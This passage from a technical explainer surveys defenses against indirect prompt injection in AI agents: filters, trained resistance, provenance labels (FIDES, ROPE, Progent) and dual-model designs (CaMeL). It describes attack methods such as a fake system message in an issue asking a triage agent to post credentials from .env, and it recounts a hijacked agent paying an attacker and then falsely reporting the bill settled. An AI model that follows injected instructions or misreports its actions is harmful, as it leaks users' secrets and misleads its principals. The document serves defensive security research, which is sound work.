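The success of an attack also depends on how much the user has left open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks into three grades:

- In a fully specified request, the user names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the message.
- In a parameter-open request, the user names the action but leaves some details to the content, as when an agent has to pay the bill in a file.
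- In an action-open request, the user leaves the action itself to the content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

These are the adaptive attack success rates for each grade, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Fully specified | Parameter-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
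| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

A filter looks for text meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. In an action-open request, the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the text, such as the tasks on a to-do list. A planted task looks like the others, so the filter has no evidence that the user would object to it.

Parameter-open requests have a milder version of the same weakness. In one banking case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained an injection. PIGuard removed most of the static version of the bill, leaving the agent with nothing to pay. The adaptive version had no sentence that read as an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard passed the whole document. The agent then paid the attacker and reported that the bill was settled.

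The action-open column depends on only 24 attack cases, built from four user tasks, so its figures are imprecise. AgentDyn has 114 such cases. Its GitHub and shopping tasks show the same pattern, with attacks succeeding up to 77.8% of the time on action-open requests and never more than 25.4% on fully specified requests under any defense. A third set of tasks, about daily life, doesn't show this pattern. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent took similar steps in those tasks however the user phrased the request, and so read similar amounts of planted text.

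For the triage agent, "deal with the new issues" is action-open, because strangers' issues determine what the agent does next. If the request is "label each new issue as a bug, a feature request or a question", an issue's content can only influence which of the three labels the agent picks. The team loses some of the convenience it wanted from an agent, but the narrower request needs no extra software and gives an action check something definite to enforce.

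### Resistance trained into the model

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injections. This avoids the main drawback of a filter, which is that it can delete data the agent needs.

The early published methods did badly in adaptive tests. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues' search raised the rate to 96%. StruQ, an older method, failed in every case they tried, although that test only required the model to produce a chosen phrase.

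They compare these failures to earlier work on image classifiers. Classifiers trained on a fixed collection of attacks learned to resist those attacks, but new ones soon got through. The training that worked generated new attacks against the model as it learned, though it still protected mainly against the type of attack used in training. OpenAI's work on Atlas follows this more successful approach.

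Newer models do resist better. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded this often against models with no added defense:

| Model | Clean utility | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

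Changing the model made more difference than adding a filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense let through 1.8% of attacks, while GPT-4o-mini with Protect AI's detector let through 15.4% and completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Developers who can choose their model should probably do so before choosing a detector. But the test ran for only six rounds, and GPT-5 Mini had also looked immune to static attacks until Nasr and colleagues let their search make up to 800 attempts.

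A filter can also cause a larger loss of useful work on a capable model, which does more of it without the filter. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, PIGuard cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

AI companies now publish injection results for their models, usually in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In August 2026, OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, wrote those attacks. Indirect attacks, the type that matters for an agent reading strangers' text, succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across the three versions. They were therefore about 75 times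 as successful as direct attacks against Sol.

Anthropic's results have also improved. The blog Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic stated that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

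These figures are not comparable enough to rank because the companies use different attacks, tasks and budgets, and they change their tests between models. For instance, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than Sonnet 4.6, part of its evidence came from a new benchmark. A comparison is fair only when both models faced the same test, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did.

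The setting can affect an attack's success more than the model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The coding result may not hold for the triage agent, which also fetches web pages and installs packages, so its environment is much less restricted than a coding test may be.

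### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Within 200 attempts on the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6% of cases without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

As with the product that catches 95% of attacks, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

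1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* at 17.8%, this formula predicts a 79% chance of success after eight attempts and near certainty after 200. The real attacker needed 200 attempts to reach about 79%.

The formula overestimates success because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success in half of all cases, and that no attempt ever works in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 10%, so the formula predicts success in more than 99.99% of cases after 100 attempts. The true figure levels off at 50%, because more attempts don't help in the cases where no attempt works.

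So a published single-attempt rate *p* gives only a range for the success rate after *k* attempts, even if the attacker doesn't learn from earlier ones. The rate is lowest, at *p*, if the attack always succeeds in some cases and never in the others, and highest, at the formula's result, if all cases are equally hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 3.77% rate on one attempt implies a rate between 3.77% and 54% after twenty.

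Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, is more useful because it already covers some repeated attempts. By the same reasoning, the chance in 100 attempts would be between 8.5% and 45%. An attacker whose attempts improve after each failure could exceed 45%.

A published rate also needs a clear denominator. Digital Applied says Fable 5's 0.41% rate is based on 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of all attempts succeed, an attacker averages 0.8 successes per scenario, which is a poor result for the defender. The result is excellent if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeds.

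The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the deployment. Anyone can open many issues on a public repository, and each one is another attempt to hijack the triage agent. An attacker can also post one injection where thousands of agents will read it. At a 0.1% success rate, it would hijack about ten of every 10,000 agents. Limiting how many issues from new accounts the agent processes, or sending an alert after several suspicious ones, reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets against a single agent. Neither measure helps against an injection that many companies' agents each read once.

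## Tagging data by source and checking actions against the tags

An attacker benefits from repeated attempts because an injection's wording affects both whether a filter catches it and how the model responds. Rewording an injection doesn't change where it came from, so a developer can record the source of each piece of data and use that record to limit what the agent does with the data.

"Provenance tagging" covers two techniques. In spotlighting, the developer marks untrusted content in the prompt and asks the model to treat it as data. With enforced source tags, a program outside the model records where data came from and checks tool calls against that record. Only enforced tags can give a guarantee, because the check doesn't rely on the model resisting the attacker's text.

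### Marks that rely on the model

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes several ways to mark text. With delimiting, the developer puts symbols such as `<<` and `>>` around a document and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. With datamarking, the developer also repeats a special marker throughout the document, so every passage contains one.

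Google tried tagging emails by inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers helped mainly by breaking the injection into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to act on it but still able to summarize the email. Little of the benefit therefore came from the model understanding who wrote the text.

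Spotlighting adds almost no overhead and stops some attacks. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested it with Alibaba's Qwen3-max in *ToolFence*, and it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 11.2% without reducing task performance when there was no attack. Against long-horizon attacks, which spread an injection over many steps, success fell only from 76.3% to 74.4%. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues almost always defeated spotlighting. The marks it adds are just more text in the prompt, and the model can still follow the instructions they surround.

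### Labels that a program enforces

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the program around the model attaches two labels to every piece of data, and the model can't edit them. The trust label records whether the data is trusted, and the secrecy label records whether it is public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

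When a result depends on several inputs, the program combines their labels cautiously. The result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and a person may read it only if they may read every input. For two inputs with permitted readers *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the result's readers are

*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>

In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorized to see the figures yet, has asked about them. The permitted readers of Priya's email are {Alex, Priya}, and those of Marco's are {Alex, Marco}. Only Alex is on both lists, so only he may read a reply that draws on both emails, and the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. The rule catches ordinary mistakes like this one as well as attacks.

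Before each tool call, the program applies fixed rules to the labels. FIDES has two basic ones:

- A call with serious consequences may proceed only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- A call that sends data may proceed only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

The secrecy rule doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it limits what the attacker can steal. Developers can also combine the rules. Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a Teams channel allows the message if the agent has read only trusted data, since any disclosure is then presumably what the user wanted. Otherwise, the rule allows the message only if every member of the channel may read it. If some members may not, the program asks the user.

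The trust rule resembles the Biba model of 1977, which Narisetty and colleagues use to compare these defenses. In that model, a program that has read untrusted data can no longer change anything more trusted than that data.

None of these rules requires anyone to recognize an attack. The program applies the same restriction to a genuine bug report, a blatant injection and an injection written in Braille, because all three come from a stranger. It limits what a stranger's text can make the agent do, much as an allowlist limits where a hijacked agent can send data.

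### The triage agent with labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) applies FIDES to an issue-triage agent very similar to the running example. A stranger files a plausible report about a failed build on macOS. The report ends with a fake system message that tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds credentials, and post its contents as a comment.

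The table shows what happens to the labels if the model treats every word it reads as true. Microsoft's agent writes to files, and the last row applies the rule for those writes to a push.

| What the agent does | Label on the new data | Label on everything read so far |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the maintainer's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
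| Reads `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to post the credentials | None | The program blocks the comment because private data would become public |
| Tries to push a change | None | The program blocks the push because the agent has read untrusted text |

The comment rule in Microsoft's code checks only secrecy. If the agent has read the issue but nothing private, an attacker can still make it post a link to malware under the team's name. A developer could prevent this by requiring trusted data for comments too, but then the agent couldn't reply to any issue it had read.

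The secrecy labels are also crude, because the sample marks every file private. Microsoft gave the agent its file-reading tool partly so that it could quote source code in replies, but quoting a line that anyone can already read on GitHub would need approval. To avoid this, a team would have to label `.env` differently from the published code.

Labels handle Invariant Labs' attack on the GitHub connector better than the company's proposed limit of one repository per session. In Microsoft's version of the rule, an agent that has read both public issues and a private repository can't post publicly without approval. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

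### How one web page restricts the rest of a task

A program can track a value it copies from one place to another, but it can't reliably determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the combined label of everything in the prompt. After the agent reads one web page, everything the model produces for the rest of the task counts as untrusted, because each new prompt contains the earlier ones.

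This rules out useful work for the triage agent. If a maintainer asks it to fix a typo that someone reported in an issue, the agent has to read the issue, after which it can't push the correction.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the clean utility figures:

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
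| Rules, with one label for the whole prompt | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Rules, with FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

When the whole prompt shared one label, the agent completed less than half as many banking tasks and nearly four-fifths fewer Slack tasks. The number did not fall for travel tasks, where the rules let most tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no secret leaks.

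### Ways to keep the agent useful

FIDES recovers some of this work by labeling individual values and hiding the untrusted ones from the model. If a user asks an agent to send a colleague their three latest emails over Slack, the program stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then requests a Slack message to the colleague with the variable's name as the text, and the program fills in the emails. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so both are trusted. The message is untrusted, but the rule can allow untrusted text in messages.

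This works only if the agent doesn't need to know what the emails say. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, a model has to read them. FIDES can pass the emails to an isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to pass an injection's instructions to the agent. The attacker can still choose the answer and so make the agent add a meeting nobody requested. Costa and colleagues left the fixed formats out of their AgentDojo tests because they thought most of the tasks didn't need them.

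Hiding data can also leave the agent with too little information to decide well. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule because the agent had used only trusted data.

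Another remedy is to ask the user to approve a call that breaks a rule. Microsoft's software can do this, and the request names the tool and the label that caused the block. If most issues lead to a request, approval fatigue returns. An attacker can also try to write an issue that makes the action look reasonable to the maintainer.

Across the four sets of tasks in the table, clean utility averaged 84.3% without rules, 41.9% with one label for the whole prompt and 50.0% with FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o, used the variables more skillfully and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. But more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads, which is often untrusted text. Even a better model can't complete all of those tasks while the rule stays in place.

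With the rules on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. AgentDojo had scored three attacks against FIDES as successes, but they discounted these on inspection, some because the program had blocked the call and others because the rules permitted the action or the attack had changed only the text of an answer. No attack broke the rules they had written, but an attack could still cause harm that those rules allow.

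FIDES also doesn't cover information that leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent contacts one site when a secret file contains a certain word and another site when it doesn't, anyone who sees the requests can learn whether the file contains that word. Preventing all such leaks would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent reads a secret, so Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee that covers only the direct movement of data.

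### When the first tag is wrong

Every later check relies on the labels that data receives when it arrives. In Microsoft's software, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, so one unlabeled web-fetching tool would let strangers' text pass every trust check. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer but would block more work until someone labeled the tools.

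Even deliberate labels can be too broad. GitHub's connector can now label everything from a public repository as untrusted and everything from a private repository as trusted. But a private repository may contain a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in, or code copied from another project. The connector would label an injection in either as trusted. It would also label the maintainers' own README in a public repository as untrusted.

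Tagging systems usually label the user's request as trusted, which is wrong when the user has copied it from an attacker. Such a system would have labeled the malicious setup prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise as trusted. ToolFence, which checks whether values come from permitted sources, has the same weakness. In one test, it allowed five of 285 unauthorized actions, all from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

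Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. An attacker who fooled the detector would then get past the label rules too.

The published tests provide little evidence about labeling errors. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could be mislabeled as trusted. A team deploying a real agent has no list of the attacks it will face. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to assign the first labels.

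Few teams use these labels yet. FIDES became available in Microsoft's Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. GitHub's command-line agent also has experimental support for it, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own connector.

### Tags on each argument

A system that puts one label on the whole prompt blocks a payment if the agent has read untrusted text, even if the user typed the account number. Several designs from 2026 instead check the source of each sensitive argument in a tool call, such as a recipient or account number.

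Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, who include four of AutoDojo's designers, divide the work as follows:

1. Before deployment, a model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the sensitive arguments, with a default rule for each. A person reviews the list.
2. When a request arrives, a second model reads only the request and trusted account details. It identifies the sources the user has named and adjusts the rules for this task.
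3. While the agent works, ordinary code records the source of everything the tools return.
4. Before a call that changes something or sends data, ordinary code checks each sensitive argument against its rule, which usually requires the value to appear in an accepted source.

ROPE accepts values from the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, and the user's records, such as an order history. The agent can still read anything and make any plan.

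In one test task, a user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email, summarize it and send her the summary. The request didn't include Lily's address, so the agent took it from her email. ROPE accepted the address because the email system had verified Lily as the sender. If an injection in the document had supplied a different address, ROPE would have rejected it, even if the agent had mistaken it for Lily's. Values must match in full, so a trusted text that mentions `notevil.com` doesn't permit `evil.com`.

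Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an argument protected this way. The proof assumes that the platform reports sources truthfully, the list of sensitive arguments is complete, and the agent's own actions can't put an attacker's values into the trusted records. They also prove that rewording an injection doesn't change whether ROPE accepts a given value. Neither proof shows that the agent picked the right value. If a request mentions two coworkers, an injection might still get the agent to write to the wrong one.

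ROPE would help much more with checking where the triage agent sends data than with checking what it sends. For example, it could confirm that a push goes to the branch the maintainer named, but not that the code is safe, because the agent writes the code itself and no accepted source contains it.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also records a source for each argument, and it combines two checks. The path check looks for a route by which untrusted or secret data could reach a dangerous action. The authority check compares the action's effects with what the user's request permits.

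ToolFence turns the request into a set of permissions. Each one specifies a tool, the accepted sources for its sensitive arguments and how many times the agent may use the tool. If the agent needs to make a call that the permissions don't cover, an isolated model can review it and add a permission.

The table gives some of the main results. PACE's attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks, and its utility is the benchmark's own score. For ROPE and ToolFence, utility means clean utility.

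| Defense | Test | Attack success, without and with the defense | Utility, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6%, 0.3% | 46.7%, 36.7% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0%, 0% | 62.6%, 59.7% |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB (long-horizon attacks), Qwen3-max | 76.3%, 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

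The rows suggest that checking each argument can reduce an agent's useful work much less than labeling the whole prompt does. They aren't enough to rank the three defenses, because the tests used different models, tasks and attacks.

### What argument tags miss

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks and four models. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. ROPE checks only tool calls, so it could not block these replies. In 21, the agent put harmful content in an action the user had wanted. For example, the user asked it to send Alice a summary, and it sent her a phishing link. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could edit.

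ROPE usually refuses in that last situation, which also blocks legitimate work. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill using the payment details in the bill. The account number appeared only there, and ROPE could not authenticate the bill's contents, so it blocked the payment even though there was no attack. Of 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE refused, 83 involved a value like that account number. Filters also had trouble with parameter-open requests like the bill payment.

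ROPE also needs a capable model to set its rules. The main results relied on Claude Opus 4.8. With the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8% because the model loosened too many of the default rules. When Ma and colleagues allowed the model only to tighten the rules, attack success fell to zero, but clean utility with the cheaper models was between 15.0% and 18.3%, about half of Opus's.

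PACE's path check blocks every path from untrusted text to a dangerous action. On a smaller set of AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model, this check alone stopped every attack but cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped every attack and kept utility at 64.6%. The version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested therefore lets an action proceed if it passes the authority check, even after the path check has blocked it. Their guarantee that no untrusted path remains applies to a stricter version, which they didn't test.

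Across eight full benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Its utility on these benchmarks was never more than three points below the undefended agent's, but on a smaller set of AgentDyn cases, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. A small adaptive search succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without PACE and in none with it. Because the search covered only 30 cases, its true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

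Much of ToolFence's protection comes from the source check on arguments. When Li and colleagues removed that check in a test with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. The agent could still use only approved tools, but attackers could choose the recipients. Removing the model that adds permissions barely affected security, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8% because the initial permissions left out steps that tasks needed.

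Attackers can also target that model. Long-horizon attacks can spread instructions over several records until a malicious action looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve too broad a permission. ROPE, which has no model that adds permissions during a task, stopped every long-horizon attack in its own test. However, ROPE was tested on AgentLAB's banking, Slack and travel cases, and ToolFence on the office workspace cases, so the difference in results may come from the tasks.

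*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes SARA, which tries to preserve more of an agent's flexibility. A tool result may suggest an action, but the action needs separate support from the user's request or from earlier steps the system authorized. For example, an account number from a web page doesn't become acceptable just because it appears again later in the task. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in the paper's four main tests. SARA relies on models to judge what a text suggests and whether an action has support, so unlike ROPE's final check, its decisions can be wrong because of how the text is worded.

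### Rules without tags

*Progent* (2025) presents a system that restricts tool calls without recording where data came from. Its policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to one tool depending on the arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the list and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the triage agent, a rule might allow comments only on issue 42.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than FIDES, which requires the agent to use FIDES's planning program. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can run as a proxy in front of an unmodified agent and requires no data labeling. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

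Without tags, a rule can check a value but not its source. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a verified supplier, and a web page gives an account number different from the supplier's. If the rules allow any payment in a valid format, both numbers pass. ROPE could tell them apart because only one came from the supplier. Progent can do so only if its rules already specify the right account.

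Progent also depends on a model to write the rules and revise them as the task proceeds. These revisions let the agent take unforeseen steps, but the model bases them partly on tool results, which may contain an injection. An attacker blocked by the rules can try to use such an injection to make the model loosen them.

### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tried that attack in June 2026. They wrote an injection that described the malicious action as harmless, already authorized and necessary, so that the model writing the rules would add one allowing it. Both that model and the agent were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The team ran the test three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments.

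| Tasks | Attack success without a defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut average attack success to about a sixth of its original level, and the attack designed to beat it succeeded less often than the standard one. Average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

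The adaptive result is weak evidence about Progent. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template and, unlike Nasr and colleagues, didn't revise it after failures. They suspect that the gentler wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. The workspace tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without it. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same 24 user tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on other tasks.

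A stronger attack has since succeeded more often against Progent. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's search on AgentDyn, more than 12% of attacks succeeded with two of the models they tested.

Narisetty and colleagues want to test next whether an attacker can succeed using only actions that the rules already permit. The triage agent's rules have to let it comment on issues, so an attacker could try to get it to recommend a malicious package in a reply to someone with a broken build. That comment would still use the correct tool, repository and issue number.

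## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Source tags and rules check what an agent does after its model has read an attacker's text. In a dual-model design, the model that plans the task and calls tools never reads untrusted content. A second model reads it but can't call any tools. FIDES borrows this idea when it passes hidden emails to an isolated model.

### Willison's two models

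Willison (2023) proposed the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, and the designer assumes that an attacker may control everything it writes. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results and refers to them by name.

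Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

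An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the assistant forward the user's mail, because the only model that can forward mail never reads that email.

Willison allowed one exception to the separation. The quarantined model's answer may go back to the planner if ordinary code can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user pastes into a request as trusted. The text it displays can also be an attack, such as a message that persuades the user to copy encoded private data into a stranger's website.

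### A safe plan with an unsafe value

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) described another gap. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

The planner's steps are to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step to this plan. But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find Bob's address, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. The attack works like the altered bill in AgentDojo.

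### How CaMeL sends Bob the document

The same paper introduces CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which keeps the two models and adds source tags and policies. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

The planner first turns the request into a short program. It sees the user's words and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the user's files. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. Simplified, the one for Bob's document might be:

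```
notes = find_recent_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes,
                                answer_type=EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, a program that carries out code step by step, then runs these lines and calls the tools. The quarantined model answers the two questions in the middle. Its second answer must have the form of an email address, so it can't be a paragraph of instructions, but it can still be the wrong address.

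Like FIDES, the interpreter labels every value it handles. Each label records the value's sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The interpreter also tracks which values depend on which others, so it can trace both `doc_name` and `address` back to the notes.

Before the last line takes effect, the interpreter runs a policy for `send_email`, a short function that receives the tool call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or refuses the call. This policy might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attached document. If the document is already shared with Bob, the email goes out. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address, the new address isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

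The policy can also interrupt a legitimate request if Bob isn't on the list yet. It doesn't check whether the document is the right one either, so an attacker who changes the document's name in the notes could still make the assistant send Bob a different file that he is allowed to read.

If the system asks the user to approve sending something, the request should show the actual address and file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses proof software to analyze 25 small examples of agents that plan before they read. In one, the user's approval covered the next message, whatever it contained. An injection could use up that approval to send private data, and the agent then couldn't send the reply the user had wanted. When the approval covered only the exact reply, an injected message with any other contents was blocked.

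The split also improves privacy. The planner needs a capable model, which usually runs on a vendor's servers, but the vendor sees only the user's request. A smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer and read the private files there.

### What planning blind costs

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its designers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

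Other teams have measured larger losses. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In 22 of the others, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 more. The team expects stronger planning models to reduce the first kind of failure, but a better planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

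Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. An ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the output first. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the format of each tool's results to that tool's description before CaMeL performed reasonably. A developer has to do this only once for each set of tools.

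They then tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks that a main agent divides among four specialists. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests that the loss from planning without seeing the data will shrink as models improve, although it was still substantial for these two.

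### What the guarantee covers

Unlike filters and trained resistance, CaMeL guarantees that text returned by a tool can't add a step to the program. This holds for any wording, including previously unseen injections, because the planner finishes the program before the text arrives.

The protection for values depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo in which a CaMeL policy allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user's request. That policy would block a legitimate variant of the task in which the recipient comes from elsewhere, yet an injection could still increase the amount. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the burden of writing and maintaining policies and the risk of approval fatigue, and they don't consider prompt injection solved.

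Some attacks work without a forbidden tool call. An attacker's text can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, such as one that tells a maintainer that a malicious change is safe. CaMeL can label the summary as untrusted, but doing so doesn't correct it.

An attacker may also be able to choose which of the planner's steps run. Suppose the program cancels a hotel booking if an email says the conference is off. A false email can then trigger the cancellation, because the plan already includes that step. Researchers call this branch steering.

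Confidential data can also leak through the quarantined model's answers. Dongol models an attacker who controls those answers completely and can make them depend on anything the model was given, including secrets. If one call contains both a stranger's email and the user's private messages, a draft reply could hide private details in characters that don't display. CaMeL's reader labels can stop that reply from reaching the stranger if the policy checks them. A plain dual-model design has no such check, so a developer should avoid putting secrets and untrusted text in the same call.

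The planner still reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and an attacker might influence both. Girrens and Wang describe a design called ACE, whose planner reads only the request. It writes its own descriptions of the tools it needs, and a later step matches them to real tools. If no real tool matches, the task fails.

Even with good policies, an outsider may learn private information from a program's side effects, such as whether it acted or how long it took.

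### Returning only a yes, a no or a fixed field

Many agents do one narrow job and don't need a custom interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns for such agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

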